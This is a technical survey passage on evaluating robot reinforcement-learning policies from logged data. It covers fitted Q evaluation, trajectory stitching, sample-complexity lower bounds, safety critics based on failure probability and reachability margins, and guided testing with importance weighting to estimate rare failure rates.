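Learned models have since improved a great deal on the D4RL tasks. *Trajectory World Models for Heterogeneous Environments* (2025) trained TrajWorld, a transformer that predicts states and rewards, on over a million trajectories from 80 simulated environments. The researchers fine-tuned it separately on each of the 15 logs for HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, and ran each policy inside it from about 1,000 starting states. On the 12 of these logs for which Fu and colleagues published rank correlations, the average was 0.11 for fitted Q evaluation in 2021 and 0.85 for TrajWorld.

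Pre-training raised the correlation from 0.49 to 0.94 on the expert log for HalfCheetah but lowered it from 0.81 to 0.31 on the medium log for Hopper. TrajWorld could also rank policies well while estimating their values poorly. On the random log for HalfCheetah, its correlation was 0.94, but its mean absolute error was 1,059, compared with 938 for fitted Q evaluation four years earlier. TrajWorld cannot output a reward outside the range in its training data, so it underestimates good policies when trained on poor runs. This error is tolerable when choosing which policy to test next, but not when deciding whether to deploy one.

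Goli and colleagues used the medium logs to evaluate ten policies for each of the same three robots, and also evaluated policies for two simpler tasks. Trajectory stitching reached rank correlations of 0.87 on HalfCheetah, 0.76 on Hopper and 0.63 on Walker2d. They count it as the best method in 11 of 15 comparisons, but policy-guided diffusion and a density-ratio estimator both had smaller errors on HalfCheetah. The density-ratio estimator also ranked the HalfCheetah policies well, with a correlation of 0.80, so the poor DICE results of 2021 do not hold for every task. These figures are not directly comparable with TrajWorld's because the discount and run length differ.

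An experiment on Hopper shows how the length of the run affects each method. The table gives the logarithm of the root mean squared error, so lower numbers are better.

| Method | 128 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory stitching | −4.34 | −1.61 |
| Importance sampling | −3.82 | −0.81 |
| Learned model, single steps | −3.66 | −1.24 |
| Policy-guided diffusion | −3.65 | −1.45 |
| Doubly robust | −3.49 | −1.14 |
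| Fitted Q | −2.23 | −0.69 |

Importance sampling was second best at 128 steps but second worst at 1,000, as the derivation above suggests. Every method, including trajectory stitching, lost accuracy on longer runs.

Trajectory stitching can also evaluate policies that are themselves diffusion models, which are now common in robotics. Importance sampling and doubly robust estimators need an explicit density for the policy's actions, which is hard to obtain from a diffusion policy. Trajectory stitching was the best method in six of nine comparisons on such policies.

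### Choosing an estimator without true values

Different networks and training settings give different estimates, and an engineer with only a log lacks the reference values that a benchmark provides for choosing between them. In ordinary regression, the engineer could hold out part of the data and select the model with the smallest squared error on it, but for critics this method can select the wrong model.

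Held-out squared temporal-difference error can be lower for a wrong critic than for a perfect one. Consider an undiscounted task where the start state leads with equal probability to a good state, which gives a reward of 10, or a bad state, which gives 0. The true values of the start, good and bad states are 5, 10 and 0. A perfect critic has a squared error of 25 on the first step, because it predicts 5 and the target is either 10 or 0, and an error of 0 on the second. A critic that outputs 5, 7.5 and 2.5 has an error of 6.25 on each step, or 12.5 in total. Its total is lower because its values for the good and bad states are closer together, so the first step's target varies less.

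van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus (2026), in *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments*, avoid squaring the error. They multiply each held-out temporal-difference error by the difference between two candidate critics at that state and action, and then average. For the correct critic, chance errors cancel and this average is close to zero whichever rival supplies the difference. In the example, the wrong critic's average stays well above zero when the perfect critic is its rival. The method selects the candidate whose worst average over all rivals is smallest, after subtracting a penalty that grows with the difference between the two critics.

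The procedure requires only sample averages and no further network training. On the full set of D4RL logs, it performed about as well as an earlier tournament method, and the differences between the variants were small compared with the remaining error. A selection rule cannot do better than the best candidate, so if all the candidates extrapolate badly, it picks the least bad one.

### How much data any method needs

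Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, asked whether a better algorithm could solve these problems. They made two assumptions that would make ordinary regression easy. First, each state-action pair has $d$ known features, and the value function of every policy is exactly a weighted sum of them. Second, the log covers all directions in feature space equally well, meaning that no feature vector is longer than 1 and the smallest eigenvalue of the features' covariance matrix is $1/d$, the largest possible under that length limit.

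For a task with a single step, a number of samples proportional to $d$ is enough. For a task with $H$ steps, they proved that any algorithm needs on the order of

$$\left(\frac d2\right)^{H}$$

samples in the worst case to estimate a policy's value within a constant error with 90% confidence. With 20 features and 20 steps, this is $10^{20}$.

The proof builds a small problem with two actions. Each step has $m=d/2$ ordinary states and one special state, and the log contains only the ordinary ones. Taking the first action in an ordinary state leads to the next step's special state, so the ordinary state has the same value as that special state. Each special state's features are the sum of the features of the $m$ ordinary states at the same step under the first action, divided by $\sqrt m$. Because values are linear in the features, the special state's value is $\sqrt m$ times that of an ordinary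 state at the same step. The value therefore grows by a factor of $\sqrt m$ with each step back from the end of the task.

The only informative rewards in the log come at the last step. They are +1 or −1, with a mean of either 0 or $m^{-H/2}$. The policy starts in a special state, whose value is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. To tell the cases apart, an algorithm must distinguish a mean reward of $m^{-H/2}$ from 0, which takes on the order of $m^H$ samples.

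The result applies to every estimator in this section because it limits the information in the log, whatever algorithm is used. It also doesn't depend on a huge state space, since the problem has only $m+1$ states per step. However, it concerns the worst problem in the class. It rules out a general guarantee based only on good features and good feature coverage, but a particular robot may be much easier to evaluate.

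Wang and colleagues give two conditions that avoid the need for an exponential amount of data. One limits the shift between the log and the new policy. At each step $h$, the feature covariance of the states that follow the logged steps, paired with the new policy's actions, must be at most $C_h$ times that of the logged features. The bound on the squared error of least-squares policy evaluation, the linear version of fitted Q evaluation, is then proportional to the product of all the $C_h$. This product can still be large. Over 1,000 steps, it is about 21,000 if every $C_h$ is 1.01, and about $10^{41}$ if every $C_h$ is 1.1.

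The other condition is completeness, which means that applying the Bellman equation to any weighted sum of the features gives another weighted sum of the same features. Together with good feature coverage, completeness makes the required number of samples polynomial in $d$ and $H$. It is a much stronger condition than being able to represent the true value function, because it also applies to all the inaccurate intermediate estimates that fitted Q evaluation produces. Adding features can break completeness, because the features must then represent the updates of more functions.

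Density ratios can remove the need for completeness. Van der Laan and Kallus show that it is enough for the fitted functions to be able to represent the correct ratio. This does not contradict the lower bound, because the policy in the hard problem visits special states, which have zero density in the log, so no such ratio exists. The log must therefore cover the states and actions that the new policy reaches, which is a stronger requirement than covering every direction in feature space.

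If coverage fails, their method can count only the reward the policy collects before it first reaches a state and action outside the log. When rewards are never negative, this total is a lower bound on the true value, apart from estimation error. For a humanoid that earns 1 per step and leaves the logged region after 100 steps, the discounted bound is 79 out of a possible 200.

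## Safety critics: the probability of failure and the distance to it

An estimate of average return reveals little about rare failures because they barely change the average. Policy A in the earlier table, for example, lost only 4.9 points to its falls. A safety critic predicts failures directly. Given a state, or a state and an action, it estimates either the probability that the policy will fail later in the run or the safety margin, which is how close the run will come to failure. Engineers build most safety critics for safety filters, programs that check each command before the robot executes it and replace those that look too dangerous. An evaluator can use the same critic to compare starting states, or to find the moment in a recorded run when a fall became likely.

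### Learning the probability of failure

Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, introduced SQRL (safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning). It needs only a signal $I(s)$ that is 1 in a failure state and 0 elsewhere. A failure ends the run. The critic's Bellman equation is

$$Q_{\text{fail}}(s,a)=I(s)+\big(1-I(s)\big)\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_{\text{fail}}(s',a')\big],$$

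where the policy chooses $a'$. Without the discount, the solution is the probability of ever failing.

Training is ordinary temporal-difference learning except for the targets. If $s$ is a failure state, the target is 1. Otherwise, it is $\gamma$ times the target network's output for the next state and action. If that output is 0.30 and $\gamma$ is 0.99, the target is 0.297.

SQRL trains the policy and the critic together, so the data come from many versions of the policy. Early versions act almost at random, so a safe action looks dangerous when unsafe ones follow it. To avoid overestimating risk in this way, Srinivasan and colleagues train the critic on a filtered policy, which never takes an action whose predicted failure probability exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$. The critic's output therefore applies to the policy with the filter on. The policy may fail more often without the filter,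 so an engineer who wants to evaluate it alone should train the critic on unfiltered runs.

In one study, the critic was first trained where failures did no harm, then used to filter actions while the policy learned a harder version of the task. A simulated four-legged robot learning to run faster fell in about 5% of runs, roughly a third as often as with standard soft actor-critic training. In a navigation task with a narrow bridge between two lava pits, the failure rate was 1%. A simulated hand dropped a cube less often than with any other method tested, but the unfiltered policy was better at rotating it.

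### How discounting distorts a probability

A failure that is certain to happen in 200 steps has a true probability of 1, but a perfectly trained critic with a discount of 0.99 outputs $0.99^{200}\approx0.13$. It outputs about the same value for a 13% chance of failing almost immediately. Discounting can also reverse the ranking of two failure probabilities. The critic outputs about 0.007 for a certain fall 500 steps away, which is lower than the 0.01 it outputs for a 1% chance of falling immediately.

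The simplified humanoid from the first section falls with probability $q=0.001$ per step. Its discounted failure value $P$ satisfies $P=\gamma\,(q+(1-q)P)$, so

$$P=\frac{\gamma q}{1-\gamma(1-q)}.$$

At a discount of 0.99 this is 0.09, although the humanoid falls in 63% of 1,000-step runs.

The distortion matters less for a filter. With a threshold of 0.2, the filter does not respond to an otherwise certain failure until it is about 160 steps away, which may leave plenty of time to avoid it. But the output will badly mislead an evaluator who reads it as a probability.

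Removing the discount creates a different problem if the run has no time limit. In *EigenSafe* (2025), Jang, Park and colleagues point out that the chance of staying safe forever is typically zero in every state of a noisy system, so it cannot show which states are safer. A critic can instead take the number of remaining steps as an input. If $Z(t,s)$ is the probability of surviving $t$ steps from a safe state $s$, then

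$$Z(t+1,s)=\mathbb{E}\big[Z(t,s')\big],$$

with $Z=0$ after a failure. Each additional step applies the same linear operation, so over long horizons its largest eigenvalue $\rho$ sets the pace of decline:

$$Z(t,s)\approx c\,\phi(s)\,\rho^{t}.$$

The eigenvalue $\rho$ describes the safety of the policy as a whole, and the eigenfunction $\phi$ describes how safe each state is relative to the others. The simplified humanoid has $\rho=0.999$ and survives 37% of 1,000-step runs. A policy with $\rho=0.9995$ would survive 61%. Jang and colleagues train networks to approximate $\rho$ and $\phi$ from recorded steps, without a model of the dynamics. The approximation assumes that the system can move between any two safe states before it fails, and it gives little information about failures in the first few steps.

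### Critics trained to overestimate failure

A critic that underestimates risk lets dangerous actions through. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, therefore add a term to the loss that pushes the estimates upward:

$$L(Q)=\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}[Q(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal D,\,a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)]\Big)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}\Big[\big(Q(s,a)-y\big)^2\Big].$$

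Here $\mathcal D$ is the stored data, $\pi$ is the current policy and $y$ is the usual bootstrapped target. The first bracket, weighted by $\alpha$, lowers the predicted risk of stored actions and raises it for actions the current policy would take.

If the critic could choose its output for each state and action separately, setting the derivative to zero would give

$$Q(s,a)=y+\alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\beta(a\mid s)}-1\right),$$

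where $\beta$ is the density of actions in the data. With $\alpha=0.1$, an action that the policy takes three times as often as the data gains 0.2, and one that it takes half as often loses 0.05. The shift is never negative when averaged over the policy's own actions, but the estimate for a single action can still be too low. If all the data come from the current policy, the ratio is 1 and the correction disappears. The loss guards against unfamiliar actions, then, and offers no protection against a critic that underestimates the risk of familiar ones.

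When the policy acts, the program samples up to 100 actions and executes one whose predicted risk is below a threshold. If none qualifies, it executes the one with the lowest predicted risk. Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested the method on five simulated tasks: moving a point through a maze with traps, moving a car through such a maze, pushing a block with a robot arm without toppling it, keeping a block inside a boundary with the same arm, and making a four-legged robot walk without falling. They report up to 50% fewer catastrophic failures than with earlier safe-exploration methods.

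With a permitted failure rate of 3%, rewards were comparable to or better than those of the other methods. Stricter limits reduced failures further but slowed learning. Quite a few failures occurred even with a limit of zero, mainly because the critic was still inaccurate early in training. The average failure rate fell below the specified limit after about 500 episodes.

The paper also proves an upper bound on the failure probability after each policy update. One term is $\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\delta$ limits how far an update can move the policy and $\epsilon_C$ is the largest average change in risk that the new actions cause in any state. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\delta=0.01$, this term is about $1{,}400\,\epsilon_C$, which exceeds 1 unless $\epsilon_C$ is below about 0.0007. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the method than the bound is.

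### The safety margin and the braking car

The second quantity comes from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a branch of control theory that works out which states allow a system to avoid failure. Let $\ell(s)$ be the signed distance from state $s$ to the failure set, negative inside it. The value function is the smallest distance along the trajectory under the best possible controller:

$$V(s)=\max_{\text{controllers}}\ \min_{t\ge0}\ \ell(s_t).$$

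The safe set contains the states where $V$ is positive. If $V$ is negative, the system eventually enters the failure set under every controller. When disturbances act on the system, $V$ is also defined under the worst permitted disturbance, which a second trained network can supply.

Suppose a car is 10 metres from a wall and can brake at 4 m/s². At speed $v$ it needs $v^2/8$ metres to stop. At 8 m/s it stops after 8 metres, so its margin is +2 metres. At 10 m/s it needs 12.5 metres, so its margin is −2.5 metres and it can no longer avoid the wall. *A Learnable Safety Measure* (Heim, von Rohr and colleagues, 2019) calls such states unviable, meaning that the system has not yet failed but failure is inevitable.

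A negative margin measures how far beyond the wall the car would have stopped. A simulator that ends the run on impact records a margin close to zero at any speed, so it has to continue the trajectory past the wall to measure that distance.

The value function satisfies its own Bellman equation,

$$V(s)=\min\Big\{\ell(s),\ \max_a V(s')\Big\}.$$

The closest approach is the smaller of the present distance and the closest approach still to come. Because it is a minimum rather than a sum over time, a near miss counts in full even if it is brief.

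### The discounted safety equation

This equation is hard to learn from because it has many solutions. For a car parked 10 metres from the wall, the equation is $V=\min\{10,V\}$ if the car stays parked. Every number up to 10 satisfies it, so a critic that outputs −5 would have no error to correct. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the update is not a contraction, meaning that repeated updates may not bring different estimates together.

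Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a discounted version:

$$V(s)=(1-\gamma)\,\ell(s)+\gamma\min\Big\{\ell(s),\ \max_a V(s')\Big\}.$$

For the parked car, the only solution is now 10. Each update multiplies the largest difference between two estimates by at most $\gamma$, so ordinary reinforcement-learning methods can be used. The solution approaches the true margin as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

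With $\gamma$ below 1, the discounted margin gives too much weight to the present distance. For a car braking towards a wall, the true margin is the final distance to the wall, but the discounted margin is a weighted average of all the distances along the way. The table assumes 20 steps per second, full braking and $\gamma = 0.99$.

| Speed | Stopping distance | True margin | Discounted margin |
|---|---|---|---|
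| 8 m/s | 8.0 m | +2.0 m | +3.0 m |
| 9 m/s | 10.1 m | −0.1 m | +1.3 m |
| 10 m/s | 12.5 m | −2.5 m | −0.6 m |

At 9 m/s the car will hit the wall, but the discounted margin is positive, which means safe. The margin is still slightly positive with a discount of 0.999 and is correctly negative with 0.9999. Engineers often raise the discount gradually during training, but a value very close to 1 brings back the slow convergence that discounting was meant to fix.

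Later work tries to use discounting without moving the boundary of the safe set. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) argues that earlier discounted versions change what the reachable set means. It constructs another discounted equation, and in its experiments the boundary agreed with a conventional solver's.

### DeepReach

If the equations of motion are known, a network can learn the margin without recorded runs or labelled values. DeepReach, which Bansal and Tomlin (2020) introduced in a paper of the same name, trains a network $V_\theta(x,t)$ to satisfy the continuous-time form of the reachability equation,

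$$\min\Big\{\frac{\partial V}{\partial t}+H(x,t),\ \ \ell(x)-V(x,t)\Big\}=0,\qquad H=\max_u\min_d\ \nabla V\cdot f(x,u,d).$$

The function $f$ gives the rate of change of the state under command $u$ and disturbance $d$. At the final time $T$, the value must equal $\ell(x)$. The term $\partial V/\partial t+H$ is the rate at which the value changes along the trajectory when $u$ and $d$ are both chosen optimally. It is zero while the closest approach is still to come.

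The braking car shows how this equation can replace labels. For distance $x$ and speed $v$, the correct value is $x-v^2/8$, provided the car has time to stop. Its slope is 1 with respect to distance and $-v/4$ with respect to speed. Under full braking, distance changes at a rate of $-v$ and speed at a rate of −4, so $H=-v+v=0$ and the equation holds. A network that output only $x$ would give $H=-v$, an error of 8 at 8 m/s. The program can compute this error at any point without simulating the car.

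Each training iteration samples about 65,000 states at random and reduces the size of the error. Constant functions can also satisfy the equation, so a second term in the loss fixes the value at the final time. Training starts at the final time and gradually works backwards, so that the known values spread to earlier times. The network uses sine activation functions because both its outputs and its slopes must be accurate. With ReLU and other common activations, the mean squared error was about ten times larger.

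Bansal and Tomlin first tested their network on a three-dimensional pursuit problem with a known solution. The volume error of the learned unsafe set was 0.43%. Describing the same two vehicles with six variables instead of three barely changed the accuracy and increased training time from 16 hours to 17. Grid solvers had been limited to about five dimensions. Bansal and Tomlin then solved a nine-dimensional problem with one pursuer and two evaders, and a ten-dimensional one in which two cars pass a stranded vehicle. The nine-dimensional solution includes positions from which the pursuer can force the evaders to collide with each other. Analysing the vehicles in pairs misses these positions.

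Bansal and Tomlin do not expect DeepReach to avoid the curse of dimensionality in general. They suggest that it succeeded in nine and ten dimensions because many common robotic systems may have simpler value functions than their number of variables implies. The humanoid has 54 dimensions, far more than any system they tried, and its foot contacts make the equations of motion hard to write down.

Accuracy is also harder to check in nine dimensions. Wang and Wu (2023), in *Enhancing the Performance of DeepReach on High-Dimensional Systems through Optimizing Activation Functions*, simulated 100,000 random states of the three-vehicle problem with the controls that the learned network recommended. The outcome contradicted the network's prediction in 18% to 28% of states, depending on the network's design, including 19% for the original design. Some of these contradictions may be due to poor controls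 rather than wrong predictions.

Singh, Feng and Bansal (2024), in *Exact Imposition of Safety Boundary Conditions in Neural Reachable Tubes*, also report that accuracy falls as systems become more complex. They build the final-time condition into the formula for the value instead of training the network to satisfy it through the loss, which improved accuracy on four tasks, including rocket landing. Neither version has its own guarantee, though other methods can add statistical error bounds to the learned set.

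### What changes when the policy is fixed

Reachability normally describes the best possible controller, whereas an evaluator wants to know about a particular policy. Suppose the car's policy never brakes harder than 2 m/s². At 8 m/s it needs 16 metres to stop, so it hits the wall with a margin of −6 metres. The reachability margin for the same state is still +2 metres, because a controller that braked harder could have stopped in time. A positive reachability margin therefore means that failure is avoidable, but the policy being evaluated may still fail. If the margin is negative, every policy fails from that state, since none can do better than the best controller.

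For a fixed policy, the search over actions disappears:

$$V^\pi(s)=\min\big\{\ell(s),\ V^\pi(s')\big\}.$$

In a deterministic system, $V^\pi(s)$ is the lowest distance reached in a single simulation from $s$ that runs long enough. *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies* (2026) uses this simplification for motion policies that are known to settle at a safe resting point within a computable time, so a finite simulation is enough. A critic is still useful because it can estimate $V^\pi$ for many states at once, even while the robot is moving.

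When outcomes are random, a critic that averages over next states can output a large positive margin for a policy that sometimes fails. If 99% of runs end with a margin of +2 metres and the other 1% fail with a margin of −2.5 metres, the average margin is +1.96 metres. Averaging over only the worst outcomes reduces this error, but the result is neither the expected margin nor the probability of failure.

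Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *λ-Reachability*, trained margin critics for fixed walking policies on the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot. They found that one-step updates carried warnings backwards too slowly. Their own method draws a random number of steps $n$, 100 on average before the limit set by the length of the run, and uses the target

$$y=\min\{\ell_t,\ell_{t+1},\dots,\ell_{t+n-1},\,b\}.$$

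With probability $0.99^n$, $b$ is the critic's estimate for the state at step $t+n$. Otherwise the target uses only the observed distances. Roughly half of all targets omit the estimate. Omitting it at random makes the update a contraction without discounting the margin itself, so accuracy depends on the lookahead.

The table shows how often each critic rated a state as safe when the robot went on to fail. The third method is plain regression on the lowest distance observed in the rest of each run.

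| Test | Random lookahead | One-step, discounted | Regression on complete runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat ground, simulated | 0.2% | 49% | 0.1% |
| Rough ground, simulated | 6% | 60% | 3% |
| Moving obstacles, simulated | 6% | 60% | 2% |
| Pushes, real robot | 20% | 45% | 20% |
| Thrown balls, real robot | 31% | 72% | 23% |

The critics were trained for only 2,000 steps, which puts one-step updates at a disadvantage, so longer training might narrow the gap. Still, an evaluator who has complete runs of a fixed policy can use regression, which was the most accurate of the three in simulation. Its labels depend on the assumption that a robot that is safe at the end of a run stays safe afterwards. Chen and colleagues developed random lookahead for cases where only fragments of runs are available.

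All the critics in the table learned in simulation, and the two better ones missed far more failures on the real robot than in simulation. In the push test, a lookahead of about two steps was slightly better than the long one. Chen and colleagues attribute this to noisy sensors, which make the distant future of a real robot less predictable than that of a simulated one.

### Probability and margin compared

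Estimating the failure probability requires only a label for failure, such as "the robot has fallen". Estimating a margin requires a distance to failure, which is easy to define for a wall but difficult for a spill or a broken cup. DeepReach also requires the equations of motion.

A margin makes better use of successful runs than a failure label does. A policy that fails once in 100,000 runs will probably not fail in 740 rollouts, so every target for a failure-probability critic is zero and the trained critic outputs zero. The same rollouts give 740 lowest head heights, and a run with a lowest height of 0.75 metres came within 5 centimetres of counting as a fall. To estimate a failure rate from these near misses, the evaluator still has to assume something about the shape of the distribution of margins near zero. A margin that jumps from +1 to −1 on contact provides no more warning than a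 failure label.

Heim and colleagues describe a graded measure that needs only failure labels. For each state, it measures how much of the action space keeps the system viable. In their toy model of a hovering spaceship, there is a height at which only one thruster setting avoids an eventual crash, so that height scores 1. They learn the measure by sampling, using a statistical model that also estimates its own uncertainty.

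When failures are rare, training batches may contain almost none. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) stores safe and unsafe steps separately and sets the proportion of each in a batch. Its critic predicts the chance of staying safe over a fixed number of future steps, which avoids the distortion from discounting. But changing the proportions alters the probabilities a network learns. If failures make up 1% of the data and half of each batch, the network will predict a 50% risk for a state whose true risk is 1%, unless the engineer corrects for the sampling. Repeating the same few failures also adds no information about other ways to fail.

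An evaluator who needs a failure rate also needs calibration, meaning that about 10% of the states given a 10% risk lead to failure. Jang and colleagues object that margins do not correspond to probabilities. A car that will stop 2 metres short of a wall is almost certainly safe on dry asphalt but may be in danger on ice. The size of a margin also depends on how the designer combines different units, such as metres of head height and degrees of tilt. Any rescaling that preserves the sign of $\ell$ leaves the safe set unchanged but changes the margins inside it.

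Networks that output probabilities are not automatically calibrated either. *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (2025) studies predictors that use camera images to estimate the chance that a system will remain safe. The systems were a cart with a pole and two simulated or model cars. The uncalibrated predictors were typically overconfident. Adjusting their outputs using held-out data consistently reduced the calibration error, even for predictions far ahead. The adjustment is valid for the conditions in which those data were collected.

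### Safety critics that work from images

Failures are easy to recognise in camera images but hard to express as a distance. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) solve the reachability problem inside a world model, a learned simulator that compresses images into a vector called the latent state and predicts how each action changes that vector. They replace $\ell$ with a second network, trained on images that people or a program have labelled safe or failed. They then use the discounted safety equation to train the critic on trajectories simulated by the world model, so its training causes no further failures in the real world.

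The classifier's loss only requires outputs above a fixed positive number for safe images and below its negative for failures, so the output is not a distance and the critic's value has no physical unit. Nakamura and colleagues set their filters to intervene when the value dropped below 0.4 in one task and 0.3 in another.

The method was tested on a simulated car with three state variables, for which a grid solver can compute the correct safe set. The image-based critic achieved an F1 score, which combines missed cases with false alarms, of 0.984, while a critic with access to the true state achieved 0.987. The image-based critic wrongly classed 0.3% of all states as safe, compared with 1.1% for the true-state critic. When the training data contained no right turns, the critic marked states as unsafe if only a right turn could save the car, because it had learned only from the maneuvers in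 the data.

In a second simulation, a robot arm had to lift a block from between two others without toppling them. In one unsafe sequence, the critic gave a negative value at step 14, as the blocks began to tip, while the classifier detected a failure only at step 28, when they had fallen. Nakamura and colleagues also compared their filter with an SQRL critic trained in the same world model, running each 50 times.

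| Filter | Succeeded safely | Toppled a block | Did not finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| SQRL, threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| SQRL, threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Reachability | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The robot toppled blocks in 10 runs with the reachability filter and in 11 with the stricter SQRL filter, so the two were about equally safe. They differed greatly in how often the robot could finish its task. This supports using a margin for filtering, but the experiment did not test which critic better estimated the failure rate.

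The reachability filter reduced spills by 63.6% for a poorly trained policy on a real robot arm picking up an open bag of sweets. Its world model had learned from 1,300 recorded runs, including 150 demonstrations that ended in spills. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) considers training data with no such failures. The critic then learns from futures predicted by the world model that no observations support, and it can give wrong values with high confidence for the states that matter most for safety.

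A camera can also miss the quantity that matters for safety. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) had a robot arm heat wax without letting it exceed 72°C. The safety filter failed to lift the pan in time in 85% of trials with only a colour camera, but succeeded in all 20 trials when an infrared camera was added. In a second task, the robot tilted an opaque bottle that might contain rice. The colour-only model assigned a failure probability below 20% to more than half of the action sequences that caused a spill, while the model with an added touch sensor did so for only one such sequence.

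Ordinary accuracy greatly understated the problem with the wax. A simple classifier using the colour camera's features was 87% accurate because most images were safe, but its balanced accuracy, which gives safe and unsafe images equal weight, was only 63%. Kim and colleagues instead estimate the share of uncertainty about safety that an image removes, which was 22% for the colour camera and 80% for the infrared camera. They also found that using infrared data only during training made the colour-only filter safer but led to more unnecessary interventions.

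Newer systems are more flexible. *AnySafe* (2025) lets a user define failure with an image at run time, and its critic treats sufficiently similar latent states as failures. *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) uses a latent safety filter for obstacle avoidance on a real Unitree G1, with variants that use a camera, a laser scanner or both. Missed failures remain a problem. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) tested its safety critic on the actions its trained policies executed, and the critic classed a non-negligible share of the unsafe actions as safe. Whether an action turned out to be unsafe also depended on what the policy did next, so some of these errors may be due to the policy recovering poorly rather than the critic misjudging the action.

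## Failure predictors that direct testing to rare failures

A failure predictor estimates the risk of failure before a run begins, from the starting condition alone, whereas a safety critic estimates it during the run. Testers use the predictor's estimate to choose which runs to carry out. Because the run itself still determines whether the policy fails, even a rather inaccurate predictor can save a lot of testing.

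Uesato and colleagues built such predictors for their humanoid and for a car in TORCS, a racing simulator. The humanoid's starting condition is its pose, and the car's is the shape of the track, described by 12 numbers. Any collision between the car and a wall counts as a failure.

### Training on weaker versions of the policy

The predictor is a classifier $f(x)$ that outputs the probability that the policy will fail from a starting condition $x$. Running the finished policy from random starts would produce far too few failures to train the classifier. The typical finished humanoid policy failed about once in 110,000 runs, so 275,000 runs, about as many as its training took, would yield two or three failures.

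Uesato and colleagues instead used the training log, which already contained the outcomes of runs by earlier versions of the policy that fell much more often. They discarded the start of training, when the policy failed very frequently, and kept the last 200,000 humanoid runs. To identify the version of the policy, the predictor also receives how far training had progressed and how much random noise the training program was adding to the policy's commands.

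Learning from the failures of older policy versions works best if the failure probability is a product $g(x)\,h(\theta)$, where $g$ measures how difficult the start $x$ is and $h$ measures how fragile the version $\theta$ is. If the older versions fail 100 times as often as the finished policy, the log has 100 times as many failures from which to learn $g$. The value of $h$ for the finished policy remains uncertain, but an error in $h$ multiplies every prediction by the same factor, so it doesn't change the ranking of the starts or the share of tests each one gets.

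For the humanoid, the predictor finds the 32 most similar poses in the log and averages their outcomes, giving closer poses more weight. If no pose in the log is similar, the output moves towards one half, so unfamiliar poses count as dangerous and are likely to be tested.

### Finding a single failure

If the predictor were perfect, the quickest way to find a failure would be to run the policy repeatedly from the start with the highest predicted risk, but a learned predictor may overestimate the risk of that start. Uesato and colleagues therefore drew 10,000 random poses, ran the policy from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this with fresh poses until a run ended in a fall. For driving, they drew 1,000 tracks at a time.

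The table shows the expected number of runs needed to find a failure, as the median over five policies per task.

| Choice of starts | Humanoid | Driving |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 110,000 | 1,000 |
| Starts that caused failures in training | 10,000 | no gain over random |
| Highest predicted risk | 33 | 5 |

Random search took 77 hours on average to find a humanoid failure, compared with 6 minutes for the guided search plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. Even 300,000 random runs, more than the policy had trained on, would have had a 6.5% chance of finding no failure. Drawing more poses before each run of the guided search reduced the median number of runs needed to find a failure, from 173 with 1,000 poses to 11 with 100,000.

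### Estimating the failure probability

A count of failures from hand-picked starts says nothing direct about how often the policy fails in ordinary use. To recover that rate, the tester draws starts from a known distribution $q$ and gives each failure an importance weight, as in off-policy evaluation. Here the weight corrects for the choice of start, not for the actions. If $d_0$ is the ordinary distribution of starts and $c_i$ is 1 for a failed run and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

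$$\hat p=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w(x_i)\,c_i,\qquad w(x)=\frac{d_0(x)}{q(x)}.$$

The estimate is unbiased if $q$ can produce every start from which the policy might fail. The choice of $q$ then affects only the variance, which is smallest when

$$q(x)=\frac{\sqrt{f(x)}\;d_0(x)}{Z},\qquad Z=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim d_0}\big[\sqrt{f(x)}\big],$$

where $f$ is the true failure probability from each start. The square root appears because the outcome of a run is random even when the start is fixed. For a small failure probability $f$, the outcome has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt f$, and the best plan gives each kind of start a number of tests proportional to that spread.

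To sample from $q$, the program draws a start from $d_0$, accepts it with probability $\sqrt{f(x)}$, and otherwise draws again. It estimates $Z$ by averaging $\sqrt{f(x)}$ over many random starts. Both steps require only the predictor, so the program doesn't need to run the policy for either.

Suppose 1% of starts are hard and fail with probability 1 in 100, while the rest fail with probability 1 in a million. The overall failure probability is about 0.000101, and $Z=0.01\times0.1+0.99\times0.001=0.00199$.

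| | Hard starts | Other starts |
|---|---|---|
| Share under ordinary conditions | 1% | 99% |
| Share of guided tests | 50.3% | 49.7% |
| Weight of one failure | 0.0199 | 1.99 |
| Expected failures in 10,000 guided tests | 50 | 0.005 |

Ten thousand random runs would produce about one failure, and the typical error of the estimate would be as large as the failure probability. With the same number of guided tests, the error is about 20% of that probability. The variance is about 26 times smaller, so guided testing needs roughly one twenty-sixth as many runs for the same accuracy.

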